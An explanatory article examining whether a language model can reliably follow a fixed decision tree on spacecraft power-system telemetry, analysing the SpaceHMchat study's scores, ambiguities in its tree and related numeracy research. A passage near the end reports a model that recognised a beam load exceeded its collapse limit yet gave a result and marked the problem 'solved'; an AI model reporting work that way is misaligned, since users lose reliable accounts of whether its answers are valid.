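# Can a language model reliably apply a fixed decision tree to spacecraft telemetry?

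## Telemetry, decision trees and what reliability means here

Telemetry is the stream of sensor readings, such as voltages, currents and temperatures, that a spacecraft sends to the ground. Operators use it to work out what state the craft is in. For routine questions they can follow a decision tree, a fixed set of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. In 2026 a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China gave a decision tree for a spacecraft power system to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model reached the right state in 50 of 50 tasks. In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System...*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take this to show that language models can carry out fully specified trees accurately. How far an operator can rely on this depends on which of several meanings of "reliable"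 applies.

### The power system and its readings

A spacecraft can have thousands of telemetry channels. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists temperature, radiation, power consumption, and the status of instruments and computers among the things they measure. Small satellites send far less. The public *On-orbit Electrical Power System Dataset of 1U CubeSat constellation for Machine Learning* contains battery and solar panel voltages, currents and temperatures from research satellites about ten centimetres on a side. The onboard computer stores a set of readings every 90 seconds, or every 10 seconds in a fast mode, and a ground station downloads them later. Operators of such satellites mostly see readings recorded recently rather than live ones. A CubeSat in low orbit is in view of a ground station for five to ten minutes at a time,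 on three to five passes a day, according to *PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026), a design proposal for diagnosis on board small satellites.

Power systems get a lot of this attention because they fail often. Di and colleagues cite figures that attribute up to 44 percent of satellite anomalies to them. NASA's 2026 survey of small-spacecraft technology divides the power system into generation, storage and distribution. Solar panels generate electricity from sunlight. Battery packs store it, and a charge regulator controls how they charge. The bus is the shared line that carries the power, and a distribution module splits it among the loads, which are the devices that use it, such as a camera or radio.

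Battery current in the Xi'an data is negative when the battery is charging and positive when it is discharging. A reading of −0.44 A therefore means that the battery is taking in 0.44 A, and the test "less than −0.1 A" picks out batteries that are charging at more than 0.1 A. A reader who overlooks the minus sign will mistake charging for discharging.

A work condition is the operating state of the whole power system. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU Spacecraft Power System (XJTU-SPS)* describes a laboratory platform and its data. The platform simulates a spacecraft that circles the Earth every 95 minutes, passing through sunlight and shadow. Its work conditions depend on whether the solar panels are lit and whether a task is running. When both are true, the choice between shunt and joint supply depends on whether the panels alone produce enough power for the loads.

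| Work condition | Light | Task running? | Where the energy goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Sunlight | No | Panels charge the batteries |
| Shunt | Sunlight, enough for the loads | Yes | Panels supply the loads and the batteries |
| Joint supply | Sunlight, too little for the loads | Yes | Panels and batteries together supply the loads |
| Discharge | Shadow | Yes | Batteries alone supply the loads |
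| Idle | Shadow | No | No load runs and the batteries do not charge |

Charging comes in three forms. The regulator can hold the current constant, hold the voltage constant, or let through only a trickle.

### Why the work condition comes first

An operator needs to know the work condition to interpret a solar panel voltage of 0.24 V, which is expected in shadow but would mean a serious fault in full sunlight. Timing can matter too. Islam and Moraliyage give the example of battery voltage, which normally dips when a satellite enters the Earth's shadow, but the same dip 20 minutes after sunlight returns points to a fault in the power system.

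Many monitoring systems still use fixed limits, as Nguyen and colleagues note, and raise an alarm whenever a value crosses one. A single limit per channel has to be loose enough for every condition, or it will trigger alarms during normal operation. Unusual readings are also often harmless. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) gives the examples of resets and calibrations, which look statistically abnormal but are not faults. In the European Space Agency mission data that Islam and Moraliyage use, 78 of the 200 annotated events are rare but normal. The Xi'an team therefore identifies the work condition first, which should reduce false alarms in the next stage and wrong diagnoses in the one after. Stottler, Finnigan and colleagues, who work on a solar power vehicle for the Moon, need the same first step for a different method in *Modular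 AI for Faults* (2025). Their system compares sensor values with a model of how the hardware should behave, and where normal operation has more than one mode, it must determine the current mode from sensor data and commands.

Recognising the state is one of four tasks that are easy to confuse. An example from Di and colleagues shows how they differ. The panels read 0.24 V, the loads draw 2.9 A in total, battery packs 3 and 4 each supply about 0.35 A, and pack 2 supplies nothing.

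- Recognising the work condition: the craft is in shadow with a load running, so the power system is in discharge.
- Detecting an anomaly: in discharge the packs should share the load, and one of them is at zero.
- Locating the fault: pack 2 has an open circuit, meaning a break somewhere in its current path.
- Deciding on a repair: operators might isolate the pack and cut power to less important loads.

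The first job has a fixed list of answers and explicit rules for choosing among them. The other three depend increasingly on experience, past cases and documents, so a perfect score on the first is only weak evidence of how well a model would do the others.

### Trees, rules and expert systems

Two questions are enough to show how a decision tree works. Both come, slightly simplified, from the tree that Di and colleagues use.

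1. Is the solar panel voltage greater than 1 V? If yes, the result is "sunlight". If no, go to question 2.
2. Is any load drawing more than 0.5 A? If yes, the result is "discharge". If no, the result is "idle".

With the readings above, the answer to the first question is "no", because the voltage is 0.24 V, and the loads make the answer to the second "yes", so the result is discharge. The path is the list of questions asked on the way to a result. This path has two questions, but a spacecraft in sunlight would need only the first, and its load currents would not affect the result. Every set of readings follows exactly one path. The tree has no result for "something is broken", so it sorts every set of readings into one of three normal states, even readings that no healthy spacecraft could produce.

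Engineers wrote diagnostic knowledge down as rules long before language models existed. *Autonomous System-Level Fault Diagnosis in Satellites using Housekeeping Telemetry* (Gizzi, Owens and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual onboard arrangement, in which limit checks catch a fault and rules prepared by experts trace the symptom back to a cause. When a fault occurs that nobody foresaw, the spacecraft waits in a protective "safe mode" until ground controllers send the right commands.

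Expert systems on the ground went further, applying a stored body of expert rules to facts about a case. *Spacecraft Environmental Anomalies Expert System* (Koons and Gorney, 1994) describes one that the Aerospace Corporation built to run on a personal computer. It held about 200 if-then rules, drawn from interviews with space scientists and engineers, and helped users judge whether the space environment had caused a satellite's malfunction. The possible causes included electric charge on the satellite's surface, charge inside its insulation, and single energetic particles striking a chip. The program worked backwards from the possible causes to the facts it needed, fetched some from databases and prompted the user for the rest.

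A typical rule covered anomalies that keep recurring when the Earth's magnetic field is disturbed. If the field was disturbed this time too, the rule gave 50 percent confidence that surface charging was the cause. A user who was only 60 percent sure of the input reduced that to 30 percent (0.6 × 50). Further rules then added to the total by a fixed formula:

new confidence = old confidence + rule's confidence × (100 − old confidence) / 100

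So a second rule worth 50 percent raised a cause from 30 to 65 percent. The program did not display causes that ended below 20 percent, and could return "Unknown".

Koons and Gorney's approach was more elaborate than a decision tree, since many rules could bear on one conclusion and none had to settle it alone. But like a decision tree, it applied one consistent set of rules to whatever the user entered. That consistency is what matters here, and Koons and Gorney based their claim of objectivity on it. Results could differ because the inputs or the available databases differed, but ordinary software applied the rules, so their application was never in doubt.

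### How a language model produces an answer

A language model doesn't provide that last assurance. It is a neural network that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict how text continues. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds.

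The prompt is the text that the model starts from. For a decision-tree task, it contains the tree written out in words, the telemetry readings and the operator's question. The model does not execute the prompt as a computer executes a program. If the model writes that 0.24 V is not greater than 1 V, it does so because the network gave those words a high probability after that prompt. A capable model gives them a high probability very dependably, and may well compute something equivalent to the comparison, but it has no separate instruction that is guaranteed to make the comparison correctly.

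Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer. Developers can ask for it with a phrase such as "let's think step by step" or, as Di and colleagues also do, by prescribing a format with a slot for each step. It helps because once the model has written "shadow" at the first step, every later token can depend on that word. Without written steps, the network has to keep its intermediate results inside its own calculations as it gets from raw readings to a final state. But the model generates its chain of thought in the same way as all its other text, so the steps may have produced the result, or the result may have been more or less settled before the steps appeared.

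### Five meanings of "reliable"

Take the same readings again, 0.24 V at the panels and 2.9 A across the loads, and suppose that a model answers "discharge".

The first thing people mean by "reliable" is that the result is right. This kind of reliability is also the easiest to achieve by luck when a tree has few possible results. Someone who picks at random among three states will be right a third of the time.

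Reliable can also mean that the steps are right. Step accuracy is the share of visited steps that the model answers correctly. A model can get a step wrong and still reach the right result. It might misquote the load current as 1.9 A, which falls on the same side of the threshold as the true value. Or it might write "no" at the second question and then answer "discharge" anyway. The second mistake is more worrying because it shows that the right result didn't come from the written steps. Each result in this small tree lies at the end of a single path, so a model that followed its own wrong answer would reach a wrong result.

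A third meaning of reliability is that the model carried out the prescribed steps. Process adherence is the degree to which it did so, whether or not the final answer is right. An ungrounded answer is a correct one that the model reached without carrying out the steps. A model might go straight to "discharge" because that word usually goes with dark panels and active loads, then fill in two steps to match. Every line it wrote would be true, so the shortcut would show only when something changed, such as the load threshold. If operators raised the threshold from 0.5 A to 3 A, the steps would now lead to "idle", but the model would still answer "discharge".

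Another measure is repeatability, the share of repeated runs on the same input that give the same result. Ordinary software is repeatable with almost no extra effort, but a language model may not be, because the software picks tokens partly at random. High repeatability doesn't guarantee anything else, since a model that misreads the sign of the battery current every time is still perfectly repeatable.

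The fifth meaning concerns input that does not fit the tree. Stottler and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor can stick at one value, or at zero. Suppose the panel voltage sensor sticks at zero in full sunlight while a load is running. The tree then gives "discharge". But the battery currents may be negative, which means that the packs are charging, and they could not charge in shadow. A sound response reports the contradiction and withholds the state, or at least marks it as doubtful. The 1994 expert system used "Unknown" for cases with too little data. Similarly, the prompt from Di and colleagues includes a last check of the sensor ranges that can return "Inspection Failed, Result Unreliable". This meaning can conflict with the third, because a model that only follows the tree will give the wrong state on such input even if it carries out every step correctly.

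### Why use a model at all?

The two-question tree takes six lines of ordinary code:

```
if panel_voltage > 1.0:
    state = "sunlight"
elif max(load_currents) > 0.5:
    state = "discharge"
else:
    state = "idle"
```

Given correct readings and a correct tree, this program certainly carries out the right steps and returns the right state, and it returns the same state on every run. It costs almost nothing to run. It lacks only the fifth kind of reliability, and a programmer can supply part of that with a few more lines that compare the battery currents with the panel voltage. A longer tree needs more lines of the same sort. A language model can at best match the program on the core task, so there must be some other reason to use one.

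Di and colleagues describe two advantages of using a language model. Operators can ask a question in plain words without making the deductions themselves or calling any program, which lets junior staff do routine work, and the system displays every step of its reasoning. Both are useful to a team with many spacecraft and few experts. Neither obviously requires the model to make the comparisons, since a program can print each step as it runs and a model can pass an operator's question to a program. It therefore remains open which tasks the model should do and which should be left to code.

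## The power-system test: a seven-step tree and fifty tasks

In the Xi'an test, an operator types a question into a chat window and names a data file and a time. Software adds the matching readings to the prompt, and the model then makes every comparison, picks every branch and writes out the result. Di and colleagues built the system, SpaceHMchat (HM stands for "health management"), with very large constellations in mind, where nobody could staff a team of senior experts for every satellite. They call it a copilot because they think responsibility for a spacecraft has to stay with people.

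### A power system in the laboratory

The readings come from hardware on the ground. One device stands in for the solar panels and another for the loads. Between them are batteries, a bus, a power distribution module, and regulators that control how the batteries charge and discharge and how surplus power flows. The readings therefore include the small fluctuations of physical equipment, but they were not sent over a radio link, and the equipment had not spent years in orbit.

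The platform has 33 sensors. Twelve measure voltage, current and power at the panels, the charge regulator, the bus and the combined loads. Nine measure the voltage, current and temperature of battery packs 2, 3 and 4. The team did not measure the other two packs, which behave similarly, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University. The last twelve sensors measure the voltage, current, power and temperature of each of the three individual loads.

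The dataset, XJTU-SPS, has separate parts for recognising the work condition, detecting anomalies, locating faults and forecasting. The work-condition part consists of six recordings, which range from 4 to 94 simulated orbits and contain no anomalies or faults. If all fifty test tasks came from these recordings, this part of the test did not include a broken power system. But they may not have, since one of the published example runs uses a moment from the anomaly recordings.

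Di and colleagues list a public code repository and state that the data are available on Hugging Face. In March 2026, according to the university's web page for the dataset, the data were still to be released once a journal had accepted the paper. Anyone looking for the data may also find *XJTU-SES* (eren DY, 2026), a similar dataset published in July. It also has 33 sensors and seems to come from the same platform, but it is for forecasting and was not used in this test.

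### The seven steps

The full tree has six questions that sort the readings and a seventh step that checks the outcome.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the solar panel voltage above 1 V? | Sunlight, go to step 2 | Shadow, go to step 6 |
| 2 | Is a load drawing more than 0.5 A? | Task running, go to step 3 | No task, go to step 4 |
| 3 | Does the load use more power than the panels produce? | Joint supply, go to step 7 | Shunt, go to step 7 |
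| 4 | Are the battery currents below −0.1 A? | Go to step 5 | Trickle charging, go to step 7 |
| 5 | Has the battery voltage risen by more than 0.05 V? | Constant-current charging, go to step 7 | Constant-voltage charging, go to step 7 |
| 6 | Is a load drawing more than 0.5 A? | Discharge, go to step 7 | Idle, go to step 7 |
| 7 | Are all sensor readings within their normal ranges? | Inspection normal | Inspection failed, result unreliable |

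Most of the questions follow from simple physics. In step 3, if a load uses more power than the panels produce, the batteries supply the rest. This can happen even in full sunlight. The simulated spacecraft normally keeps its panels pointed at the sun, but they catch less light when it turns towards the Earth to photograph the ground. Step 5 works because a battery's voltage rises while the regulator feeds it a constant current, and stays flat once the regulator holds the voltage constant instead. The length of time over which one looks for the rise matters a good deal, but the question as worded here doesn't specify it.

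Step 7 is the only protection against readings that make no sense, and it is weak because it only compares each sensor with a range. In the example of the broken battery pack, pack 2 supplied 0 A while packs 3 and 4 supplied about 0.35 A each. The permitted range for battery current in the published runs is −0.7 to +0.5 A, so a model that carried out step 7 perfectly would have no reason to fail the inspection because of pack 2. The fault shows in the difference between the packs, which step 7 doesn't check. Step 7 would also miss a panel voltage sensor stuck at zero, because one of the published runs gives the normal range for that sensor as 0 to 32 V.

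### Turning the tree into a prompt

For now, people have to write the tree, and Di and colleagues convert it from a branching diagram into a list of if-else instructions. The first step is something like: if the solar panel voltage is greater than 1 V, record "sunlit area" and go to step 2; otherwise record "shadow" and go to step 6. Each branch ends with the number of another step, so the list keeps the structure of the diagram. The team expects that more capable models will one day build a digital twin, a running simulation of the spacecraft, from its design documents instead of relying on a tree.

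The prompt also fixes the form of the answer. For each step, the model fills in a template with what it is confirming, the reasoning with the actual readings, a yes or a no, what to record, and which step comes next. The final line repeats the work condition. Writing down the next step probably helps the model, because once it has written "move to step 3", it doesn't have to work out its position in the tree again.

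Three notes follow the template. Under the first, if some readings in a segment fall above a threshold and others below it, as they would when the spacecraft enters shadow, the model should split the segment at the change and apply the tree to each part. Under the second, the model should raise an alarm if it finds features that don't fit any normal state, even though most users only care about normal data. This goes beyond the tree and could in principle catch the broken battery pack that step 7 lets through. But the note gives no rule for what counts as abnormal, so the model has to use its own judgement.

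The third note allows the model to shorten step 7 to "Inspection Normal" when it finds nothing wrong. This keeps answers readable, but an operator who sees those two words can't tell whether the model compared any of the 33 readings.

### One run from question to result

In one published run on the 94-orbit recording, the operator asks the model to check a few readings from around 19:38:27 on 22 October 2024 and say what condition the spacecraft is in. The conversation is in Chinese, with an English translation below it. The model goes through four steps in its answer.

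1. The three panel voltages are 20.914, 20.871 and 20.937 V. All exceed 1 V, so the model records sunlight and goes to step 2.
2. Load 1 draws 2.544 A in all three readings, and loads 2 and 3 draw nothing or almost nothing. The model records that task 1 is running and goes to step 3.
3. Load 1 uses 29.134, 29.093 and 29.078 W, while the panels produce 17.7, 17.8 and 17.7 W. The load uses more, so the model gives the state as joint supply in sunlight with task 1 running, and goes to step 7.
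4. At step 7 the model goes through the sensors one group at a time, compares them with their limits and records a normal inspection.

Readings that the tree did not use support its result. Load 1 needs about 11.4 W more than the panels produce. The battery currents are positive, between 0.144 and 0.423 A, so the packs are discharging, as they should be in joint supply. The panel voltage of about 20.9 V also fits, since it is roughly 30 V in another published run where the batteries are charging and no task is running. The record has one inconsistency, a total load power of 26.3 W, which is less than load 1 uses alone, but the battery currents still indicate joint supply.

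The comparisons in this run are easy, since 20.9 V is far above 1 V and 29.1 W is well above 17.7 W. The closest comparison in the published examples is at step 4 of the charging run, where the current of battery pack 4 is between −0.123 and −0.126 A and the threshold is −0.1 A. The model handles both the negative sign and the small difference correctly. At step 5 it compares each voltage of pack 2 with the previous one, finds a rise of 0.002 V and a fall of 0.001 V, and correctly concludes that neither exceeds 0.05 V.

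### The scores

Di and colleagues report six figures for work condition recognition, five of them from counting and one from timing.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work conditions | 50 of 50 | Results that match the true label |
| Correct steps | 350 of 350 | Steps with the right inference |
| Coherent steps | 350 of 350 | Steps free of contradictions |
| Complete reasoning | 349 of 350 | Answers that cover all necessary conditions |
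| Stable results | 10 of 10 | Repeat tests that give the same result |
| Average time | 2.907 seconds | Analysis, calculation, reasoning and decision |

Guessing among seven possible results would almost never produce fifty correct answers out of fifty, so the main score is evidence that the model used the readings. Whether it also shows that the tree is correct depends on where the true labels come from. If the team took them from the schedule it ran on the platform, the score shows that the tree describes the power system correctly and that the model followed it correctly. If the labels come from the same thresholds as the tree, the score shows only that the model followed the tree.

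The fifty tasks may also have covered the tree's seven results unevenly, because the team chose them at random and a spacecraft doesn't spend equal time in every state. Di and colleagues count only six work conditions in their data. One of their lists has constant-current and constant-voltage charging but no trickle charging, and another has "fast" and trickle charging. So at least one of the seven results may have had no examples. A table of the scores for each result would show whether this happened.

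The model lost one point for completeness because it wrote some redundant information in one step, which didn't affect the reasoning or the result. This deduction is slightly odd, since completeness measures whether anything is missing. The definition of completeness also refers to whole answers, of which there were 50, while the score is out of 350.

The paper describes the repeat test differently in its text and its table of scores. According to the text, the team ran the same sample ten times and got the same result every time. The table defines stability as a result that does not change over five rounds, which would mean ten samples and fifty runs. If the text is correct, the test shows repeatability for only one set of readings, perhaps an easy one. The table's version would be considerably better evidence, though still for only ten sets.

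The average time of 2.9 seconds is hard to reconcile with the published runs. The chat window shows 20.3 seconds of thinking for the joint-supply run and 12.5 seconds for the charging run. Even the question "What can you do for me?" took 3.0 seconds. The charging run's output was 1,546 tokens, so producing it in 2.9 seconds would require more than 500 tokens a second. Perhaps the team timed the tests on faster equipment, used shorter answers, or left out the thinking, though its definition includes "logical reasoning". The difference hardly matters for one satellite, but the system was built for large constellations, and 10,000 consecutive checks would take about 8 hours at 2.9 seconds each or 56 hours at 20.3 seconds each.

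SpaceHMchat also did well on its other three tasks, though not as well as on the first. To detect anomalies, the model runs existing detection programs. It completed 49 of 50 tasks at the first attempt and all 50 in the end. To locate faults, the team trained a smaller model on past data, which identified the right fault in 89.43 percent of more than 85,000 samples. For maintenance advice, the model searches a library of documents. The team judged all 50 of its answers helpful, and 939 of the 965 references in them led to a document readers could open.

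### How many steps the model really judged

350 divided by 50 is exactly seven, the number of steps in the tree. But no set of readings goes through all seven.

| Result | Steps visited | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge or idle | 1, 6, 7 | 3 |
| Joint supply or shunt | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 |
| Trickle charging | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 4 |
| Constant-current or constant-voltage charging | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 5 |

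One of the published runs suggests where the other steps come from. It ends in constant-voltage charging and lists steps 3 and 6 as "not triggered", for a total of seven steps. The joint-supply run and the other charging run leave out skipped steps, and fifty answers like those two would contain fewer than 350 steps. The team therefore most likely counted seven steps for every task, including the steps the model skipped.

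On that assumption, the model had to judge readings at between 150 steps (if every task took the shortest path) and 250 steps (if every task took the longest). The other 100 to 200 steps needed no telemetry. A model can still fail to write "not triggered" in the right place, but that answer follows directly from the jump in the step before. This is an inference from the published runs and the shape of the tree, and the individual answers would confirm or refute it.

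Step 7 occurs on every path and doesn't choose between states, so excluding it reduces the number further, to between 100 and 200 decisions that led to a result. But a single step can contain many comparisons, so the lower count doesn't mean that the model did less work than the team claims. Step 2 in the joint-supply run covers three loads at three moments, and a full inspection at step 7 goes through dozens of readings. The total of 350 mixes real judgements with skipped steps, and the more skipped steps there are, the easier it is to get a high score. A model that made a mistake in 5 of 150 real judgements would have a step accuracy of 96.7 percent, but including 200 correctly skipped steps would raise it to 98.6 percent.

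In this test the model made no mistakes, so the percentage is 100 either way. What changes is the amount of evidence behind it.

### What the comparison leaves out

To show what their method adds, Di and colleagues put the same question to the base model, Qwen3-235B, without any of their additions. Qwen3-235B is an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team chose the Qwen family for SpaceHMchat partly because users can run it on their own computers and keep their data private.

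The base model did badly when asked for the work condition during a period of less than a minute. It answered that the spacecraft was in "nominal work conditions across all major subsystems" and reported no problems in attitude control, communications or computing, although the platform has no sensors for them. SpaceHMchat identified the condition as constant-voltage charging in sunlight with no task. Di and colleagues conclude that their prompt and chain of thought are effective, and that the base model fails because it gives conclusions directly, without prior information.

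Most importantly, the base model was not given the tree, which includes "constant-voltage charging" but not "nominal" as a possible answer and sets the threshold for battery current at −0.1 A. A human engineer with the same question and no procedure might well have given a similarly useless answer. The two systems may also have worked from different readings, since the base model quotes a panel voltage of 29.42 V and SpaceHMchat quotes 28.746 V for the same period. The comparison consists of one published exchange, with no score for the base model over the fifty tasks.

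The comparison shows that the whole package works much better than a bare question, but not how much of the improvement comes from having the procedure and how much from writing out the steps. This distinction matters to an operator. If the written steps are what make the result right, shortening them to save time is dangerous. If the tree alone is enough, the steps are mainly there for people to read.

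An experiment with four versions of the prompt would separate the two:

| | Result only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| No tree | Readings and the list of seven results | The same, with an instruction to reason step by step |
| Tree | Readings, list and tree | Readings, list, tree and the answer template |

Every version would use the same model, tasks and readings. For the versions without written steps, the experimenters would have to switch off the model's thinking before its answer, because otherwise it would work through the steps there. Comparing the two versions with a tree would then show the effect of writing out the steps when the procedure is available, and comparing the two with written steps would show the effect of the procedure.

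The versions without a tree would probably get some tasks right, since a model that knows some electrical engineering can guess that dark panels and an active load mean discharge. It should struggle more with the three kinds of charging, because the team chose the boundaries between them. Both versions with a tree might score almost perfectly on readings as clear as those in the published runs, so the tasks would have to include values near the thresholds to reveal any difference. It would also be worth running the tree as an ordinary program on the same tasks. Wherever its output differed from the true label, the fault would be in the tree or the data, and changing the prompt could not fix it.

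## Writing the tree and supplying the readings

Anyone who applies the tree from Di and colleagues by hand soon has to make decisions that the text leaves open, even though the steps have numbers, thresholds and jumps and the paper describes them as "fully specified". The model made sensible decisions in the published runs, but nothing in the prompt ensures that it will make the same ones next time, or that another model would.

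### Gaps in the published steps

Steps 2 and 4 both depend on the word "each". The question at step 2 is whether the currents of each load exceed 0.5 A. In the joint-supply run, the model answered yes when only load 1 was active, so it took "each load" to mean "any load". The question at step 4 is whether the current of each battery pack is below −0.1 A. In one charging run, the model answered yes because the currents were "all less than −0.1A", which suggests that "each pack" means "all packs". This is uncertain, because no published run has packs on both sides of the threshold. The Chinese answers use the same character, 各, at both steps, so the translation didn't cause the apparent difference in meaning.

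An engineer would probably choose the same meanings, since one active load is enough for a task and healthy packs charge together. But if a model took "each load" strictly and applied it to the joint-supply readings, it would answer no at step 2 because loads 2 and 3 are idle. It would then record "no task" and go to step 4. The batteries are discharging, so their currents are positive and not below −0.1 A. The model would therefore report trickle charging with no task, although the spacecraft was running a 29 W load partly from its batteries. Step 4 contributes to the error because it counts every current that is not below −0.1 A as trickle charging, even a positive one.

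Step 2 is also missing a jump. Its "no" branch leads to step 4, but its "yes" branch has no next step specified. The model went on to step 3, presumably because it comes next in the list.

At step 5, the model has to decide whether the battery voltage has risen by more than 0.05 V, but the step doesn't specify a time window. Suppose the voltage rises steadily by 0.01 V per second. Over 2 seconds it gains 0.02 V, and the result is constant-voltage charging. Over 10 seconds, the same steady rise adds up to 0.10 V, and the result is constant-current charging.

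The published runs differ in which voltages the model used. In one, it compared successive readings of pack 2, which the platform records once a second. In another, it gave a range for the voltages of all the packs, 16.765 to 16.769 V, over a 52-second period the operator had asked about. Both runs ended in constant-voltage charging, which was probably right. But if the model always compared successive readings, a battery would have to gain 0.05 V every second, or 3 V a minute, to count as constant-current charging. A pack at about 16.8 V can hardly sustain that rate, so the model would almost never report this state. Because the question only concerns a rise, a falling voltage also leads to "constant-voltage charging".

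Step 3 compares the power of a single load with the power of the panels. In another constructed example, two loads run at once and use 15 W each, while the panels produce 20 W. Neither load alone uses more than 20 W, so the result is shunt. But together they use 30 W, so the batteries must supply the other 10 W. This error matters only if two tasks can overlap. The published results each name one task, and perhaps the platform never runs two at once. In that case step 3 works, but it depends on a scheduling rule that isn't in the prompt.

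The last constructed example is a fault in sunlight with no task running. Pack 2 has an open circuit and reads 0 A, while packs 3 and 4 charge at −0.44 A, about the same current as in one of the published runs. If "each" means "all" at step 4, the answer is no and the result is trickle charging, although two packs are taking in more than four times the threshold current. The same fault left the work condition correct during discharge, but here the work condition is wrong, so the anomaly detection that follows would start from the wrong state.

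Only the range check at step 7 remains, and its wide battery range would let all three readings through, as it would during discharge. A tight range for trickle charging, say −0.1 to 0 A, would catch the problem, but only by failing the two healthy packs and passing the broken one. If "each" were taken to mean "any", the model would go on to step 5 and get the charging state right, but the broken pack would still pass the wide range check.

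Under step 7, the model must check the sensors "according to the output work condition", so the limits could differ between states. The published prompt has only the placeholder "XXXX" where the limits would be. In the joint-supply run, the battery range would allow a pack to charge at 0.7 A, even though the batteries are supposed to be helping to power the loads in that state. The team may have used one wide range for every state.

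### A repaired version

The version below keeps the published thresholds for steps 2 to 5. The windows and tolerances are only illustrations, and engineers would have to set them from recordings of the spacecraft in question. Four rules apply throughout:

- The window is the last 60 seconds before the chosen time, or the last 5 minutes for step 5. The value of a channel is its median over the window, except at step 5, which uses the change from the first 10 seconds to the last 10.
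- Units are volts, amperes and watts. A negative battery current means charging.
- If more than 10 percent of a channel's readings are missing, every step that needs that channel ends in "cannot decide".
- "Cannot decide" ends the run without a work condition. The answer names the step and the readings responsible.

| Step | One result | The other result | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least one load is above 0.55 A: record every such load, go to step 3 | All three loads are below 0.45 A: no task, go to step 4 | The highest load is between 0.45 and 0.55 A |
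| 3 | The loads together use over 1 W more than the panels produce, and the battery currents add up to more than 0 A: joint supply, go to step 7 | The loads together use over 1 W less, and the battery currents add up to 0 A or less: shunt, go to step 7 | Anything else |
| 4 | All three packs are below −0.11 A: go to step 5 | All three packs are between −0.09 and 0 A: trickle charging, go to step 7 | Anything else, such as packs that disagree |
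| 5 | Every pack gains over 0.06 V: constant-current charging, go to step 7 | Every pack changes by less than 0.04 V: constant-voltage charging, go to step 7 | Anything else |

With these steps, the two 15 W loads lead to joint supply if the battery currents agree. The open-circuit pack leads to "cannot decide" at step 4, where the readings of 0, −0.44 and −0.44 A indicate a fault in pack 2. The joint-supply run still gives joint supply. The window also has to suit how often readings are stored, because a CubeSat that stores them every 90 seconds will have at most one in a 60-second window.

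The tolerances would make the repaired tree end in "cannot decide" for a while during many healthy charges. The current falls gradually during constant-voltage charging, so every pack has to pass through the gap between −0.11 and −0.09 A, and the packs will not all do so together. In the published charging run, pack 4 was already at about −0.12 A while the other two were at −0.16 A. Engineers could shorten the undecided period by keeping the previous state until the readings clearly belong to a new one.

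Step 7 needs limits for each state and a comparison between the packs. A maximum difference of 0.1 A would suit charging, since the packs in the published charging runs differ by only about 0.04 A. That limit would wrongly fail the joint-supply run, where the battery currents range from 0.144 to 0.423 A. Even with good limits, an open circuit is hard to detect during a real trickle charge, because a healthy pack's current is also close to zero then.

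### Getting a model to use the exit

Other systems also let the model decline to give a definite answer. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a fault-diagnosis system for industrial plants in which the model can name a fault, request data from another sensor, or answer "uncertain" with a list of possible faults. But a model might still give a definite answer when it has found a good reason not to.

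In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load or speed was above the limit at which the beam collapses or the disk bursts, so at least one of the requested quantities didn't exist and the right response was "cannot solve". Anthropic's Opus 5 calculated the limits precisely when asked for them separately. It also solved all 20 valid beam problems, but it rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones. In one answer, it correctly stated that the load was about 30 percent above the collapse load, then gave a result anyway and marked the problem "solved".

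The form of the question greatly affected how many impossible designs were rejected. On 40 new impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer with one status at the end. When asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 and rejected no valid designs. On the original beams, clearer instructions about when to decline raised rejections from 3 to 10 out of 20, and a separate status for each quantity raised them to 14. The advantage of separate statuses didn't carry over consistently to new designs.

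The published tree has the layout that worked badly here, in which the model writes out a work condition first and judges whether the result is reliable at the end. It would be safer to ask, as a separate question, whether the readings fit one of the states before the model names one. Yang and Wang also suggest such a check, but they want it tested on cases that full answers get wrong.

### Comparing numbers written as text

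The tokens that make up a number may not match its mathematical parts. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to explain the well-known error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The last tokens of the two numbers may be "11" and "9", and 11 is larger than 9. Writing both numbers with the same number of decimals, as 9.11 and 9.90, removes this source of error. The threshold in step 4 should therefore be written as −0.100 A if the readings have three decimals, such as −0.124 A.

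Simple threshold checks are now easy, even for fairly old models. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models readings from indoor air and safety sensors, along with the limit for each sensor. When a single sensor exceeded its limit, each model got between 97.5 and 100 percent of the comparisons right. The readings were over the limit by anywhere from 400 percent down to 1 percent, the latter being, for example, 70.7 parts per million of carbon monoxide against a limit of 70. Presenting the readings in a table instead of prose did not consistently help, and GPT-4o did significantly worse with tables.

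Mixed units make the task harder. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven small and medium-sized open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They measured how close each pair was by the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities:

margin = log(first number) − log(second number) + log(first unit) − log(second unit)

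Here each unit is expressed in a common base unit, so a centimetre is 0.01 m. For 110 cm and 1.2 m the margin is about −0.04, and the minus sign means that the second length is larger. Accuracy was high for large margins and fell sharply near zero. For metric lengths with margins within 0.2 of zero, meaning one length was at most about 1.6 times the other, the true margin explained only 2 percent of the variation in one model's preferences. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76 percent. The same errors are likely if a spacecraft reports some currents in milliamperes and others in amperes, and converting everything to one unit first avoids them.

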